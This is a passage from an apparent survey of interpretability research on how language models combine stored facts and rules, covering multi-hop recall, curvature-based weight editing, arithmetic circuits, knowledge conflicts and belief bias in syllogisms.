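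Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, tried to exclude shortcuts before looking for the two-step path. They started with 82,020 questions such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", whose bridge entity is John Lennon and whose answer is Yoko Ono. They gave each model two shortened versions of every question:

- "The spouse of the performer is" leaves out the song. A model that still answers "Yoko Ono" may just be naming a popular answer.
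- "The spouse of Imagine is" leaves out the performer. A model that still answers "Yoko Ono" may have a direct association between the song and the answer.

Biran and colleagues removed a question from a model's test set if that model answered either version correctly. This left between 70,334 and 74,056 questions for each of the six models.

This filter catches only shortcuts strong enough to produce the answer from a shortened prompt. It would miss a direct association that adds a few logits to the answer but is too weak to produce it alone. It would also miss a case where the model had memorised the spouse of the performer of "Imagine" as a single fact but needed the whole phrase to retrieve it.

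To find the bridge entity inside the network, Biran and colleagues used Patchscopes, a method that copies activations into a separate prompt designed to make the model name and describe the entity they represent. For questions that the models answered correctly, they could read the bridge entity, such as "John Lennon" at the end of the song title, in 46% to 75% of cases, depending on the model. The bridge entity usually appeared before the answer. In LLaMA 3 8B, which has 32 layers, the bridge entity first appeared at layer 8.9 on average, and the answer first appeared at the end of the prompt at layer 13.5.

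*Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) also found a division between earlier and later components in GPT-2 Large by intervening on individual attention heads in 100 cases. The heads that mainly affected the bridge entity tended to be in earlier layers than those that mainly affected the final answer, although many heads affected both.

### When the answer appears before the bridge

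If a model works through a question one fact at a time, the bridge entity should always appear before the answer. Liu and colleagues used Patchscopes to test this in GPT-J and Llama3-8B, including on questions that chain three or four facts. They studied questions that the model answered correctly and whose individual facts it could also recall.

In Llama3-8B, the final answer to four-hop questions first became readable at layer 4.2 on average, while the first bridge entity became readable at layer 5.6. Liu and colleagues call this layer-order inversion. The table shows how often the answer appeared first in individual questions, counting only those for which they could read both entities:

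| Facts in the chain | Questions | Answer readable before the first bridge entity |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 258 | 37.2% |
| 3 | 185 | 46.0% |
| 4 | 116 | 69.8% |

In two-hop questions, the bridge entity appeared before the answer on average, at layer 4.6 compared with layer 10.1. Liu and colleagues write that they saw no inversion of this order, but it was inverted in over a third of the individual questions. In GPT-J, the averages stayed in the expected order even for four-hop questions.

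The measurement is less reliable in early layers, where Patchscopes can produce random text. This text often contains well-known places, and a single chance match with the answer is enough to make the answer seem to appear early. Liu and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis after discarding the outputs least similar to the question. The inversion in four-hop questions remained, though it was sometimes small. With one version of the filter, the answer appeared at layer 5.8 and the first bridge entity at 5.9.

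Liu and colleagues propose that models don't follow a strict sequence. In their account, early MLPs recall many related facts at once, some more strongly than others, and later attention layers extract the ones that fit the question. The words near the end of the prompt can prompt recall of a likely answer before the model has identified every bridge entity. Liu and colleagues compare this early recall to intuition. They write the probability of a correct answer as a sum over paths, which in simplified notation is

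$$P(\text{correct})\approx h\,p_1p_2\cdots p_n+d\,q+\dots$$

The first term covers the step-by-step path, where $h$ is the probability of taking that path and $p_i$ is the probability of getting step $i$ right. The second term covers direct recall, where $d$ is the probability of using it and $q$ is the probability that it gives the right answer. The remaining terms cover any other paths.

The formula suggests why direct recall might matter more in longer questions. If each step succeeds 90% of the time, a two-step chain succeeds 81% of the time and a four-step chain 66%. Direct recall doesn't depend on those steps, so its share of the correct answers grows if everything else stays the same. But Liu and colleagues don't measure the probabilities of the paths, and the formula describes the model's behaviour at a high level. Inside the network, contributions add up as logits, not probabilities.

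Their interventions give more direct evidence. They added noise to the subject's name, patched activations from the noisy run into the normal run one at a time, and measured how much the probability of the correct answer fell.

In GPT-J, disrupting the last few tokens of the question in early layers did more damage than disrupting the subject, and the damage increased with the number of facts. In Llama3-8B, the stronger model, disrupting the last tokens did much less damage than disrupting the subject. Liu and colleagues conclude that direct recall has more influence in weaker models and on longer questions. However, the experiment can't show whether the last tokens carried a recalled answer or only the identity of the subject for later layers to use. Liu and colleagues describe their interpretation as hypothesis-driven, and they tested no model with more than 8 billion parameters.

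Some calculations do follow a clear sequence. When Anthropic's researchers gave Claude Opus 4.5 the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", the Jacobian lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 reaching the top rank at successively later layers. The model is unlikely to have stored an association between those numbers and 49, so it may have been unable to recall the answer directly. Many factual questions, by contrast, contain words that the model already associates with the answer.

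### Why the second fact can be out of reach

A model that has stored both facts may still show a compositionality gap because it stored the second fact in layers that have already run by the time it identifies the bridge entity. Biran and colleagues compared right and wrong answers and found that the bridge entity appeared later for the wrong ones in four of the six models. In LLaMA 3 8B, the delay was three layers.

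The researchers tested the explanation by copying an activation from a later layer back into an earlier layer at the same position and continuing the forward pass from there. The model can then use its earlier layers again, this time on the bridge entity. For up to 66% of the questions that a model had answered wrongly, at least one such copy produced the right answer. That figure is an upper bound, because the researchers tried many pairs of layers and counted a success if any pair worked.

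In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied the problem in an eight-layer model trained from scratch. They invented 2,000 entities and 200 relations and linked them at random into 40,000 facts, so the model couldn't guess answers from general knowledge. They trained it on every fact individually and on 273,600 two-hop questions with their answers, but kept 5% of the facts out of those questions.

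The trained model answered new two-hop questions perfectly when both facts came from the 95% of facts outside the reserved set. After more training, it also improved on questions whose first fact came from the reserved set. But when the second fact came from the reserved set, its accuracy stayed close to chance, even though it had learned that fact individually.

To find out why, Zhang and colleagues looked at layer 5, where the model had identified the bridge entity but not yet the answer. They replaced the bridge entity's activation with one for the same entity from a different fact. Early in training this usually spoiled the answer, but later it usually didn't, and accuracy on new questions rose at the same time. The model had apparently learned to represent an entity the same way whichever fact led to it, so the first step was working.

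The problem lay in the second step. For single facts, a linear formula could predict the final layer's activation from layer 5 almost perfectly. This suggests that the lower layers had retrieved the answer and the upper layers only converted it into output. For two-hop questions, the upper layers had to retrieve the second fact. They had learned to do this for facts that appeared as the second step of training questions, but not for the reserved facts.

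Facts that researchers edit into a model often have a similar limitation. Zhao and colleagues tested ROME, a method that changes individual facts in a model's MLPs, on GPT-2 XL. The edited model recalled the new facts 61.5% of the time but correctly answered only 17.8% of the two-hop questions that depended on them. When Zhao and colleagues adjusted the components of a circuit for multi-hop questions instead, the model correctly answered 64.8% of the two-hop questions. ROME may have done poorly on two-hop questions because the edit didn't reach the layers that perform the second lookup, or because an old shortcut survived the edit and still favoured the previous answer.

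Zhang and colleagues addressed this by running the same four layers twice in each forward pass, so that the second run can look up the second fact with the same weights that the first run used for single facts. In the version based on GPT-2, accuracy on the invented facts rose to 97% when only the second fact came from the reserved set, and to 84% when both did. On real facts from Wikidata, the corresponding figures were 79% and 66%. An ordinary model can get a similar second chance to look up the second fact by writing the bridge entity down.

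## Whether recall and rule-following use separate machinery

A model can name the capital of the state containing Dallas by recalling two facts and combining them. One part of the network might store facts while another applies rules to them. If so, researchers should be able to damage either ability and leave the other intact. Several groups have tried this since 2025, and their results seem to conflict, partly because they use "memorisation" to mean different things.

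### Recitation, facts and rules

Verbatim recitation means reproducing a passage, such as the opening of the US Constitution, word for word. Recalling a fact doesn't depend on the wording, so a model that has stored the capital of France can give it in answer to many different questions. Applying a rule can produce an answer the model has never seen, such as the sum of two unfamiliar numbers, although the model may have memorised the rule itself.

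Even recitation may involve more than one mechanism. In *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery*, Lasy, Knees and Woltran (2025) studied GPT-Neo-125M, a small open model. They searched about 16 million Wikipedia passages and found 4,047 where the model, given 50 tokens, reproduced the next 50 exactly. They then shortened each opening until the model's output departed from the original, to find the point where a single token determines whether the model recites or writes something new.

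The circuit researchers found for starting a recitation also controlled whether it continued. Corrupting that circuit partway through a recitation cut the model's accuracy on the next memorised token from 97% to about 13%. A smaller circuit for continuing a recitation had much less influence on whether one started. These circuits may be incomplete, because they worked when the researchers replaced activations with values from closely matched text but mostly failed when the replacements were zeros or averages.

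### Removing rarely used weights

The strongest evidence for separation comes from an experiment on OLMo-2 7B, an open model with public training data. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) removed parts of the model's weights that seemed to matter for very few texts, then tested which abilities remained.

The method relies on the loss, a number that measures how badly a model predicts text. Curvature describes how sharply the loss rises when the weights move away from their trained values in some direction. A small change to the weights raises the loss much more in a highly curved direction than in a flat one.

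Reciting a memorised passage depends on precise weights, so the loss on that passage curves sharply in certain directions. Other passages depend on other directions. If a small change in one direction adds 10 to the loss on one passage in 10,000 and nothing to the rest, the average loss rises by only 0.001. A change that adds 0.1 to the loss on every passage raises the average 100 times as much. Averaged over many texts, the loss is therefore nearly flat in the directions used for recitation but still curved in those that many texts share.

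To estimate the average curvature, Merullo and colleagues ran about 20 million tokens through the model. At each MLP weight matrix, they recorded the incoming activations and how sensitive the loss was to the matrix's output. From these records they calculated a set of input directions $v_j$ and a set of output directions $u_i$. Any weight matrix $W$ is a sum of components that each read from one input direction and write to one output direction:

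$$W=\sum_{i,j} c_{ij}\,u_i v_j^{\top}$$

Here $c_{ij}$ is the strength of the component. Its estimated curvature is $\lambda_i\mu_j$, where $\mu_j$ measures how strongly ordinary text activates the input direction and $\lambda_i$ measures how sensitive the loss is to the output direction. In two of the three MLP matrices in each of layers 23, 24 and 25, the researchers kept the components with the highest curvature, enough to make up 60% of the total, and set the rest to zero. The calculation doesn't require a list of memorised passages, though they used one to choose the layers.

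The edited model kept very different shares of its original scores:

| Ability | Share of original score kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Answering from a supplied text | 93–99% |
| Recalling facts | 74–86% |
| Mathematics, mostly arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

On TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, accuracy fell from 78.0% to 64.8% when the model answered from memory, but only from 76.0% to 72.0% when the prompt included the relevant Wikipedia page. Accuracy on expressions like "False or not (True) and False" rose from 76.4% to 81.2%.

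Surprisingly, the edit harmed arithmetic more than recall of facts, even though arithmetic follows rules. In one problem, Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. The edited model wrote the same steps as the original model and correctly found 80 and 160, but then added 20 + 80 + 160 and got 220 instead of 260.

Merullo and colleagues say they can only speculate about which tasks suffer and why, but they suggest that the model may have memorised small sums, or may calculate them with precise weights that it uses for little else. The addition module in Llama-3.1-8B makes the second explanation plausible. Its 28 neurons apply a general procedure, but most ordinary text requires no addition, so the weights of such a module could look nearly flat on average.

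The edit also affected some facts more than others. Accuracy on the relation between companies and their chief executives, one of the rarest tested, fell 78% from its original level, while accuracy on common relations, such as countries and their largest cities, barely changed. Both kinds of question require recall, so the edit seems to separate rarely used weights from widely used ones, and to separate recall from reasoning only to the extent that the two differ in how widely used their weights are.

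The edit also left the attention heads untouched. In a logic problem or a question with a supplied text, the necessary information is in the prompt, where attention can retrieve it. The model may have kept its performance on these tasks partly because they depend less on the MLPs in layers 23 to 25. On some of the logic tests, the model also had little ability to lose. When it judged whether an argument was valid, it scored 54% before the edit and 52% after, both close to guessing.

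For comparison, the researchers tried BalancedSubnet, a method that learns which individual weights to switch off to stop a model from reciting chosen passages. Recitation of similar passages fell from 99.9% to 6%, while accuracy on TriviaQA fell only from 78.0% to 76.6%. This suggests that a model can lose its ability to recite passages but keep most of its factual recall. However, the model often responded to the openings of memorised passages by repeating the word "measure", so the method may have disrupted its output without erasing the passages.

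### An experiment with sixty questions

The evidence would be clearer if one set of components mattered only for recall and another only for reasoning. Fartale, Kattamuri and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models*, report finding both in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They used 30 recall questions, such as "What is the capital of France?", and 30 reasoning questions. Some reasoning questions supplied two facts to combine. Others were puzzles from linguistics competitions, in which the model had to work out the grammar of an unfamiliar language from a few translated sentences.

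The researchers identified layers, attention heads and neurons that were more active on one kind of question, then disabled them:

| Components disabled | Fall in recall | Fall in reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Recall components | 15% | 2% |
| Reasoning components | 3% | 14% |
| Random components | 2% | 2% |

Separate machinery should produce this pattern, but the experiment is very small. With 30 questions of each kind, each question accounts for 3.3 percentage points. If the figures are percentage points, the large falls amount to four or five questions and the small ones to less than one.

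The two sets of questions also differ in ways other than the need to reason. One reasoning question states that Paris is the capital of France and that France is in Europe, then asks which continent Paris is in. It is longer than a simple question about a capital and includes the facts needed to answer it. Components that handle long prompts or conditional sentences could therefore be mistaken for reasoning components.

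The proposed locations for recall and reasoning are inconsistent too. Fartale and colleagues conclude that early layers support recall and later ones support reasoning. But in their repeated tests, the layers that consistently favoured reasoning were 1, 2 and 18, while those favouring recall ranged from 3 to 25. They also extend the conclusion to Llama and Mistral models in their abstract, but describe experiments only on Qwen.

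### Memorised errors that depend on correct computation

Some evidence for shared machinery comes from models that had to memorise wrong answers. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained a four-layer transformer from scratch on 40,000 four-digit sums and gave 5% of them false answers, such as 3012 + 2473 = 7143 (the correct sum is 5485). Every digit of a false answer was wrong, so correct addition couldn't produce any part of it.

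They also trained an eight-layer model on questions about invented people, such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?", with a random person as the answer to 5% of them. Both models had to memorise the false answers to fit the training data and follow the general pattern to answer new questions.

The addition model learned the pattern first. By step 4,000 of training, it predicted the correct first digit for nearly all the mislabelled sums, although it had seen only the false answers to them. After step 5,000 it began to memorise. By the end it gave the false answers almost perfectly and still solved new sums. (The modular addition network did the reverse.)

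After memorising a false answer, the model still computed the correct one. At the second-to-last layer, the logit lens gave the correct first digit for about 50% of the mislabelled sums and the false digit for about 10%. At the last layer, the figures were about 0% and 100%. Du and colleagues saw the same sequence when they trained a larger model, with the architecture of Qwen2.5-0.5B, from scratch on the same task.

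They then extracted one circuit for answering new questions and another for producing the memorised errors. The circuits overlapped substantially, and the one for new questions was often contained in the one for errors. For addition, this overlap is weaker evidence of shared machinery than it seems, because the circuit for errors included a very large share of the model's connections, and a circuit that large would contain much of almost any other.

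The interventions are more convincing. In the questions about people, the model apparently used the identity of Adam's mentor to retrieve a memorised false answer, even though that answer had nothing to do with the mentor and the model could have linked the whole question to it directly. When Du and colleagues removed the directions in the residual stream from which a probe could read the mentor's name, the memorised errors became much less likely, especially when they did this at layer 2. Correct answers to new questions suffered even more.

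In the addition model, memorisation slightly changed neurons that already took part in adding. One neuron responded to sums between 2,000 and 4,000 and between 7,000 and 9,000. It kept this pattern after the model memorised the wrong answer 6108 for 3536 + 4028, but its activity on that problem fell from 2.07 to 0.18, which reduced the support for the correct answer, 7564. Restoring the activations that a higher layer's MLP had before memorisation largely removed the memorised errors, and the model could still solve new sums.

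These models stored exceptions to a rule they had already learned, and the easiest way to do that may be to make a small correction to the rule's output. The result may not apply to ordinary facts, such as Tokyo being the capital of Japan, because no rule produces them. But it does show that a memorised answer can depend on the same intermediate results as a computed one.

### How models apply logical rules

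None of these experiments shows how a model applies a rule of logic. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, using prompts such as "A is True, B is False, C = (¬A or ¬B). C is". The symbol ¬ means "not", so C is true. The letters have no meaning outside the prompt, so stored beliefs can't help or interfere. The problems covered 11 types of rule, and in some the model had to work out an intermediate truth value first. It had to answer immediately, without writing any steps.

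The researchers tested two Qwen3 models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct. To see at which layers each part of the prompt mattered, they replaced the activations for the facts, the expression or the final question with averages, one layer at a time. Replacing the facts did the most damage in early layers, the expression in middle layers, and the question in late layers. This order held in all four models and didn't change when the researchers put the expression before the facts.

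The researchers also changed one fact so that the answer flipped, then copied activations from the original prompt into the altered one. Copying had the most effect at the token that completed each part of the prompt. This token was the truth value of a fact in early layers, the end of the expression in middle layers, and the end of the question in late layers. The model therefore seems to gather information at these tokens and pass it along. However, the truth values of the facts still had some direct influence in late layers, and this influence tended to be greater on harder problems.

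Chen and colleagues identified three types of attention head that could carry out this process. Splitting heads attend to the commas between clauses, transmission heads carry information to the end of a clause, and fact-retrieval heads attend back to the truth values. In Qwen3-14B, ablating 64 fact-retrieval heads reduced the gap between the probabilities of the right and wrong answers by 0.74, while ablating 64 heads without an assigned role increased it by 0.04.

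The roles were much less distinct in the other model families. Llama's accuracy fell to about the same level whichever type of head the researchers ablated, and Mistral's fell sharply even when they ablated heads without a role. Both models also did poorly on the task. The analysis included only problems that a model answered correctly in both the original and the altered version. When the facts came first, these made up 38% of problems for Llama and 35% for Mistral. Random guessing would get both versions right 25% of the time, so many of these correct answers may have been lucky guesses.

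Applying a rule in this task involves a kind of lookup, since some heads retrieve truth values. But these heads retrieve the values from the prompt, not from the model's weights, so the experiment doesn't compare rule-following with recall of stored facts. Chen and colleagues also found the layers at which the MLPs matter, but not the operations they perform, so the experiment doesn't show where the model computes "not" and "or".

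### Expressions with several operations

Recall and rule-following are especially hard to tell apart in an expression such as 3 + (6 − 2). A model might compute 4 and then add 3, or it might reach 7 without computing 4. In *Memory or Reasoning?*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked for such intermediate results in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Using Patchscopes, they copied activations into an expression made of zeros, such as "0 + (0 − 0) =", and checked which number the model then produced.

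The expressions fell into three groups according to how readable their intermediate results were from layer to layer. In one group, intermediate results became readable at the last position starting at about layer 31, then became less readable as the final result became easier to read. This suggests that later layers used the intermediate results to compute the answer.

To test this, Li and colleagues took expressions of the form $(a-b)+(c-d)$ and disabled the attention heads most important to the MLP at layer 33, where the two differences were readable, or at layer 36, where the final result was readable. The table shows how often they could still read each number:

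| Heads disabled | $a-b$ | $c-d$ | Final result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 36% | 81% |
| Top 16 for layer 33 | 35% | 33% | 27% |
| Top 32 for layer 33 | 27% | 21% | 26% |
| Top 32 for layer 36 | 47% | 42% | 21% |

Disabling the heads for layer 36 left the differences readable but disrupted the final result. Disabling 32 heads for layer 33 disrupted all three numbers, as expected if the model computes the final result by adding the differences. But disabling only 16 of those heads made the differences slightly less readable and the final result much less readable. The small effect on the differences seems insufficient to explain the large effect on the final result, so the heads probably also carry other information that the final step uses.

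Other expressions didn't show this pattern, but the absence of a readable intermediate result is weak evidence that the model had memorised their answers. A complete table of answers is implausible, since even the sums of three whole numbers with a total below 1,000 would need about 167 million entries. The model could instead combine all the numbers at once rather than in pairs, or hold intermediate results in a form that Patchscopes can't read.

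Li and colleagues found the clearest split between arithmetic operations. Expressions with addition or subtraction relied on one group of attention heads, those with multiplication on another, and those with division on a third. One head in layer 32 moved numbers to the last position for addition and subtraction but was useless or slightly harmful for multiplication and division. Two calculations can therefore use different components even when both follow rules.

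The components Li and colleagues identified also seem to support calculation in general, not just particular expressions. They trained smaller models on expressions built up in two or three rounds, letting the important components change faster than the rest. On expressions built up in seven rounds, this raised accuracy from 15% to 33%, while ordinary training raised it to 22%. They conclude that neither "memory" nor "reasoning" accurately describes how the models do mixed arithmetic.

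### What selective damage can show

Damaging one ability and sparing another doesn't prove that they use separate machinery, because one may be more fragile. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the same component supports arithmetic and logic, and that the correct answer usually beats the next-best answer by 2 logits in arithmetic and 6 in logic. An edit that cuts both leads by 3 logits would make most arithmetic answers wrong but change few logic answers. Arithmetic may well have smaller leads, because a sum has many plausible wrong answers close to the right one, while a true-or-false question has only one alternative.

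Neuropsychologists have the same problem when a brain injury impairs one ability more than another, so they look for a second patient with the opposite impairment. They call the pair of opposite impairments a double dissociation. The edit to OLMo-2 shows only half of this pattern. The other half would require an edit that destroys logical reasoning and leaves recall intact. Both halves appeared in the experiment with 60 questions, but that sample is too small to be conclusive.

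A double dissociation can occur even when two abilities share much of their machinery. In the addition model that memorised false sums, ablating two heads that read the leading digits harmed correct addition more than memorised errors. Ablating two heads that read the second digits harmed the memorised errors more. Yet the model produced those errors by altering the neurons it used to add. The two abilities shared these neurons but differed in how much they relied on the leading and second digits.

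Recall and rule-following therefore seem to be partly separate, but the division depends on how widely a model uses the weights involved as well as on the kind of task. Recitation, recall of rare facts and, at least in OLMo-2, arithmetic depend on weights that the model doesn't use for most text. Logical reasoning about facts in the prompt depends on those weights much less.

Swapping information inside a model gives better evidence than damaging the model, because researchers can predict the particular new answer a swap should produce. Replacing "Texas" with "California" changed the answer from "Austin" to "Sacramento", and weakening the model would be very unlikely to have that effect. A similar test could use questions that a model can answer either from memory or by applying a rule. Researchers would change only the internal value that the rule uses. If the answer changed to match, it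 would have come from the rule. If it stayed the same, it could have come from memory.

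## How competing routes are combined into one answer

When a model's memory supports one answer and the prompt or a rule supports another, the model must still produce a single token. Each candidate's logit is always the sum of the routes' contributions, but the routes can affect one another in different ways before those contributions are added.

The contributions of competing routes may add together, with each route supporting its candidates by an amount that doesn't depend on the others. For example, one route may give an answer's rough size and another its last digit, which together make 95 the leading candidate. One route may also suppress another, either by lowering the logits of its candidates or by weakening the components that carry it out. Or a cue in the prompt may select a route by changing how much influence that route has, without favouring any particular answer.

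Suppose memory adds 3 to the logit for "Apple" and the prompt adds 5 to the logit for "Google" (the numbers are invented). Removing the prompt route leaves Apple's logit unchanged if the two routes only add, but raises it if the prompt route was also suppressing the memory route. To test whether a cue selects between the routes, researchers can change only the cue and leave both routes intact. A cue that selects should shift the balance between memory and prompt on many questions, whatever the answers are, while a component that only adds support should keep favouring the same words.

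A component that lowers the logit of "Google" fits two of these descriptions. It suppresses a rival answer by adding a negative number, while the route that supports "Google" still contributes its 5 logits.

### Weak contributions that add up

A number is divisible by 6 if it is divisible by both 2 and 3. A network could check the two conditions independently and add the results into a score for "yes". The score would start at −1.5 and gain one point if the number is even and one point if it is a multiple of 3. The number 12 then scores 0.5, 8 scores −0.5 and 7 scores −1.5. Only multiples of 6 score above zero, because passing one check does not add enough points.

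Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up the Facts*, use this example to explain how Pythia-2.8b, a small open model, recalls facts. They call a method additive if several components independently raise the correct answer's logit, the components favour different sets of candidates, and the correct answer benefits from the overlap. Some components may favour a wrong answer on their own.

Their prompts had the form "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of". An attention head's output is a weighted sum over the positions it reads, so they could divide its effect on a logit between the subject ("The Colosseum") and the relation ("is in the country of"). If one source contributed over ten times as much as the other on average, they named the head after that source. They found four kinds of contribution:

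| Component | Main effect on the logits |
|---|---|
| Subject heads | Raise facts about the Colosseum, such as "Italy" or "Rome" |
| Relation heads | Raise many countries, whatever the subject |
| Mixed heads | Do both, and favour the correct country |
| MLPs at the last position | Raise many countries without favouring the correct one |

Subject heads often supply facts about the subject that are irrelevant to the question. On "Michael Jordan is from the country of", one of them still raises the score for "basketball". The model's top candidates also included other facts about the subject and other answers of the requested kind, as would be expected if the model adds two contributions, neither specific to the correct answer.

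Researchers suspect that models combine several short computations because these are easier to learn than one long chain. With softmax, a little support for wrong answers also has little effect on the output, provided that the correct answer scores well above them.

The contributions aren't fully independent. In the mixed heads, even the part that comes from the relation tokens often favours the correct country, because earlier layers have moved information about the subject into those tokens. Preliminary results also suggest that relation heads depend more on the subject in larger models. The study used a small number of handwritten prompts and included only those for which the correct answer was among the model's top ten tokens.

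### A refusal that recognition switches off

Claude 3.5 Haiku gives two different responses to a question about Michael Batkin, a name it doesn't recognise. If a user asks in a chat which sport he plays, it apologises and says it can't find a record of him. If it has to continue the plain text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it writes "Pickleball".

Lindsey and colleagues found support for both a guess and a refusal in the chat. Features related to sport push the model to name one, but the "can't answer" features push it more strongly to begin an apology. The "can't answer" features receive input from features that are active on chat prompts in general, so refusal seems to be the default. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen it. So far, the contributions to each response add up, and the model gives the response with the larger total.

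When the question is about Michael Jordan, his name activates features for known people and known answers. These features inhibit the "can't answer" features, so "basketball" has much less competition.

Lindsey and colleagues tested this by boosting the known-answer features in the question about Batkin, and the model named a seemingly random sport, or chess. When they suppressed those features in the question about Jordan, it sometimes answered with words like "Hypothetical". But boosting the unfamiliar-name features wasn't enough to make it refuse the question about Jordan. The interventions also had to be very strong compared with the features' normal activity, so the researchers think they have found only part of the mechanism.

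The inhibition seems to depend on whether the model recognises a name, which it can do without having an answer. Asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper that he didn't write. Several known-answer features were active, though less so than for Jordan. Suppressing them strongly enough made the model refuse.

### One result with two uses

Selection can determine how a model uses a result it has already computed. In "(4 + 5) * 3", the features for 4 + 5 support both the answer 9 and the path to 27. Lindsey and colleagues found another group of features that respond to the type of expression. These favour using the 9 as an intermediate step, and the model answers 27.

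A network can build a switch from addition and a threshold, without any component that compares 9 with 27. Suppose that a feature on the path to 27 becomes active only if its inputs add up to more than 3, and that the 9 and the sign of a further operation supply 2 each. The feature then turns on only when both inputs are present.

The evidence for selection is weaker here than for the refusal circuit because it comes from reading a single attribution graph, which Lindsey and colleagues call only suggestive of a general strategy. If they are right, suppressing the expression-type features but not the features for 4 + 5 should make the model more likely to answer 9.

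### When the prompt contradicts a stored fact

A model's memory and the prompt can also support conflicting answers. In *Competition of Mechanisms*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) gave models 10,000 prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". GPT-2 small repeated the false statement in 96% of cases and gave the true answer in 4%. Pythia-6.9B, a larger model, gave the true answer in 30%.

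Two late attention heads in GPT-2 small accounted for about 70% of the opposition to the false answer. In the iPhone example, both attend to "Google" and lower its logit, rather than looking up the real developer and raising "Apple". Ablating the pair reduced the share of true answers from 4.1% to 0.7%. Multiplying the heads' attention to the false word by five raised it to 50%, although this changed only two of the model's 33,264 attention values. A similar change to three heads in Pythia-6.9B raised that model's share of true answers from 30% to 50%.

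These heads don't need to contain the fact. If "Google" loses enough support, "Apple" can become the top answer with the support it already had from other parts of the model. A true answer therefore partly reflects how strongly the model suppresses copying, which makes it weaker evidence of how well the model recalls the fact.

Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025) confirmed the role of the heads in a reproduction, *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, but found problems with the prompts. Without the false statement, GPT-2 small ranked the true answer first on only 5,179 of its 10,000 prompts, so in almost half of the supposed conflicts the stored fact wasn't the model's top answer anyway.

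Over half of the prompts were about vehicles or computers, and nearly all of these asked the model to name the company behind a product. Names like "Honda Aviator" contain the answer, so the model could copy it from the prompt instead of recalling it. Strengthening the two heads made true answers more common than false ones in only three subject areas, including vehicles and computers.

The wording of the prompt mattered about as much as the attention heads did. On a cleaned set of prompts, strengthening the heads raised GPT-2 small's share of true answers from 5% to 46%. Following the false statement with the question "What company developed iPhone?", instead of repeating the sentence, gave 49.8% true answers with no change to the model. Unlike a question, a repeated sentence seems to encourage word-for-word copying.

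When Dotsinski and colleagues combined the question with the stronger heads, only 175 of 4,329 prompts still produced the false answer, but more than 1,300 produced neither the false answer nor the true one. We would expect this if the heads lower the false answer's score without raising the true answer's score.

In Llama 3.1 8B, a newer model, changing the most influential attention heads found raised the share of true answers only from 15% to 22%. Many more heads may affect the answer in this model, or the logit lens may have missed the important ones.

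*Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (2024) distinguishes "memory heads" from "context heads" in a model's later layers. It reports that removing context heads increased models' use of memory by 44.0%, while removing memory heads increased their use of the prompt by 38.5%. After experiments on six model architectures, *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (2025) concluded that the same component can contribute to both roles. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) cites evidence that a head can switch roles when the degree of conflict between memory and prompt changes slightly.

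The split between attention heads and MLPs looks somewhat clearer in models that also process images. *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (2025) reports that when a picture contradicts stored knowledge, a small group of late attention heads pushes the output towards what the picture shows, while the MLPs push it towards the stored knowledge.

### When a valid conclusion is false

Logic and belief can conflict too. A syllogism is an argument with two premises and a conclusion, such as "All canines are cats. All canines are dogs. Therefore, some dogs are cats." This one is valid even though its conclusion is false, because the conclusion would have to be true if the premises were (and if canines exist). People tend to accept or reject syllogisms based on whether they believe the conclusion, which is called belief bias.

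When a syllogism uses letters instead of real things, the model has no beliefs about them to draw on. In *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024) studied how GPT-2 Medium completes "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are". Its early layers favour B, which followed "All A are" the first time. Several attention heads then detect that B appears twice, and a head in layer 11 uses this to suppress B. Later heads carry information about the letters to the last position, where C becomes the top prediction. As in the iPhone example, the model gives the right answer partly because it suppresses a word it would otherwise copy.

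The circuit was still necessary when the researchers replaced the letters with words, as in "All pilots are people. All people are blond." But additional heads that carry everyday knowledge seemed to affect the result. Kim and colleagues call this contamination of the logical mechanism and suspect that it increases with model size.

Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, measured belief bias in ten newer models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. They built 1,280 syllogisms that covered every combination of valid or invalid argument and true or false conclusion. The table shows how often two of the models judged validity correctly when they had to answer at once:

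| Argument and conclusion | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Valid, true | 100.0% | 97.3% |
| Valid, false | 60.9% | 60.9% |
| Invalid, true | 67.5% | 90.8% |
| Invalid, false | 98.0% | 97.1% |

If $A$ is accuracy, the size of the bias is the average of two gaps:

$$CE=\tfrac12\left[(A_{\text{valid, true}}-A_{\text{valid, false}})+(A_{\text{invalid, false}}-A_{\text{invalid, true}})\right]$$

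A score of 0 means belief makes no difference, and 1 means belief decides every judgement. Qwen2.5-32B scored 0.348 and Qwen3-14B scored 0.213. When the models wrote out their reasoning first, these scores fell to 0.096 and 0.014.

Stronger models seem to have less of this bias. In *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025), 12 of 14 models did better when logic and belief agreed. The difference was under 2 percentage points for the best models and as much as 46.9 points for weaker ones.

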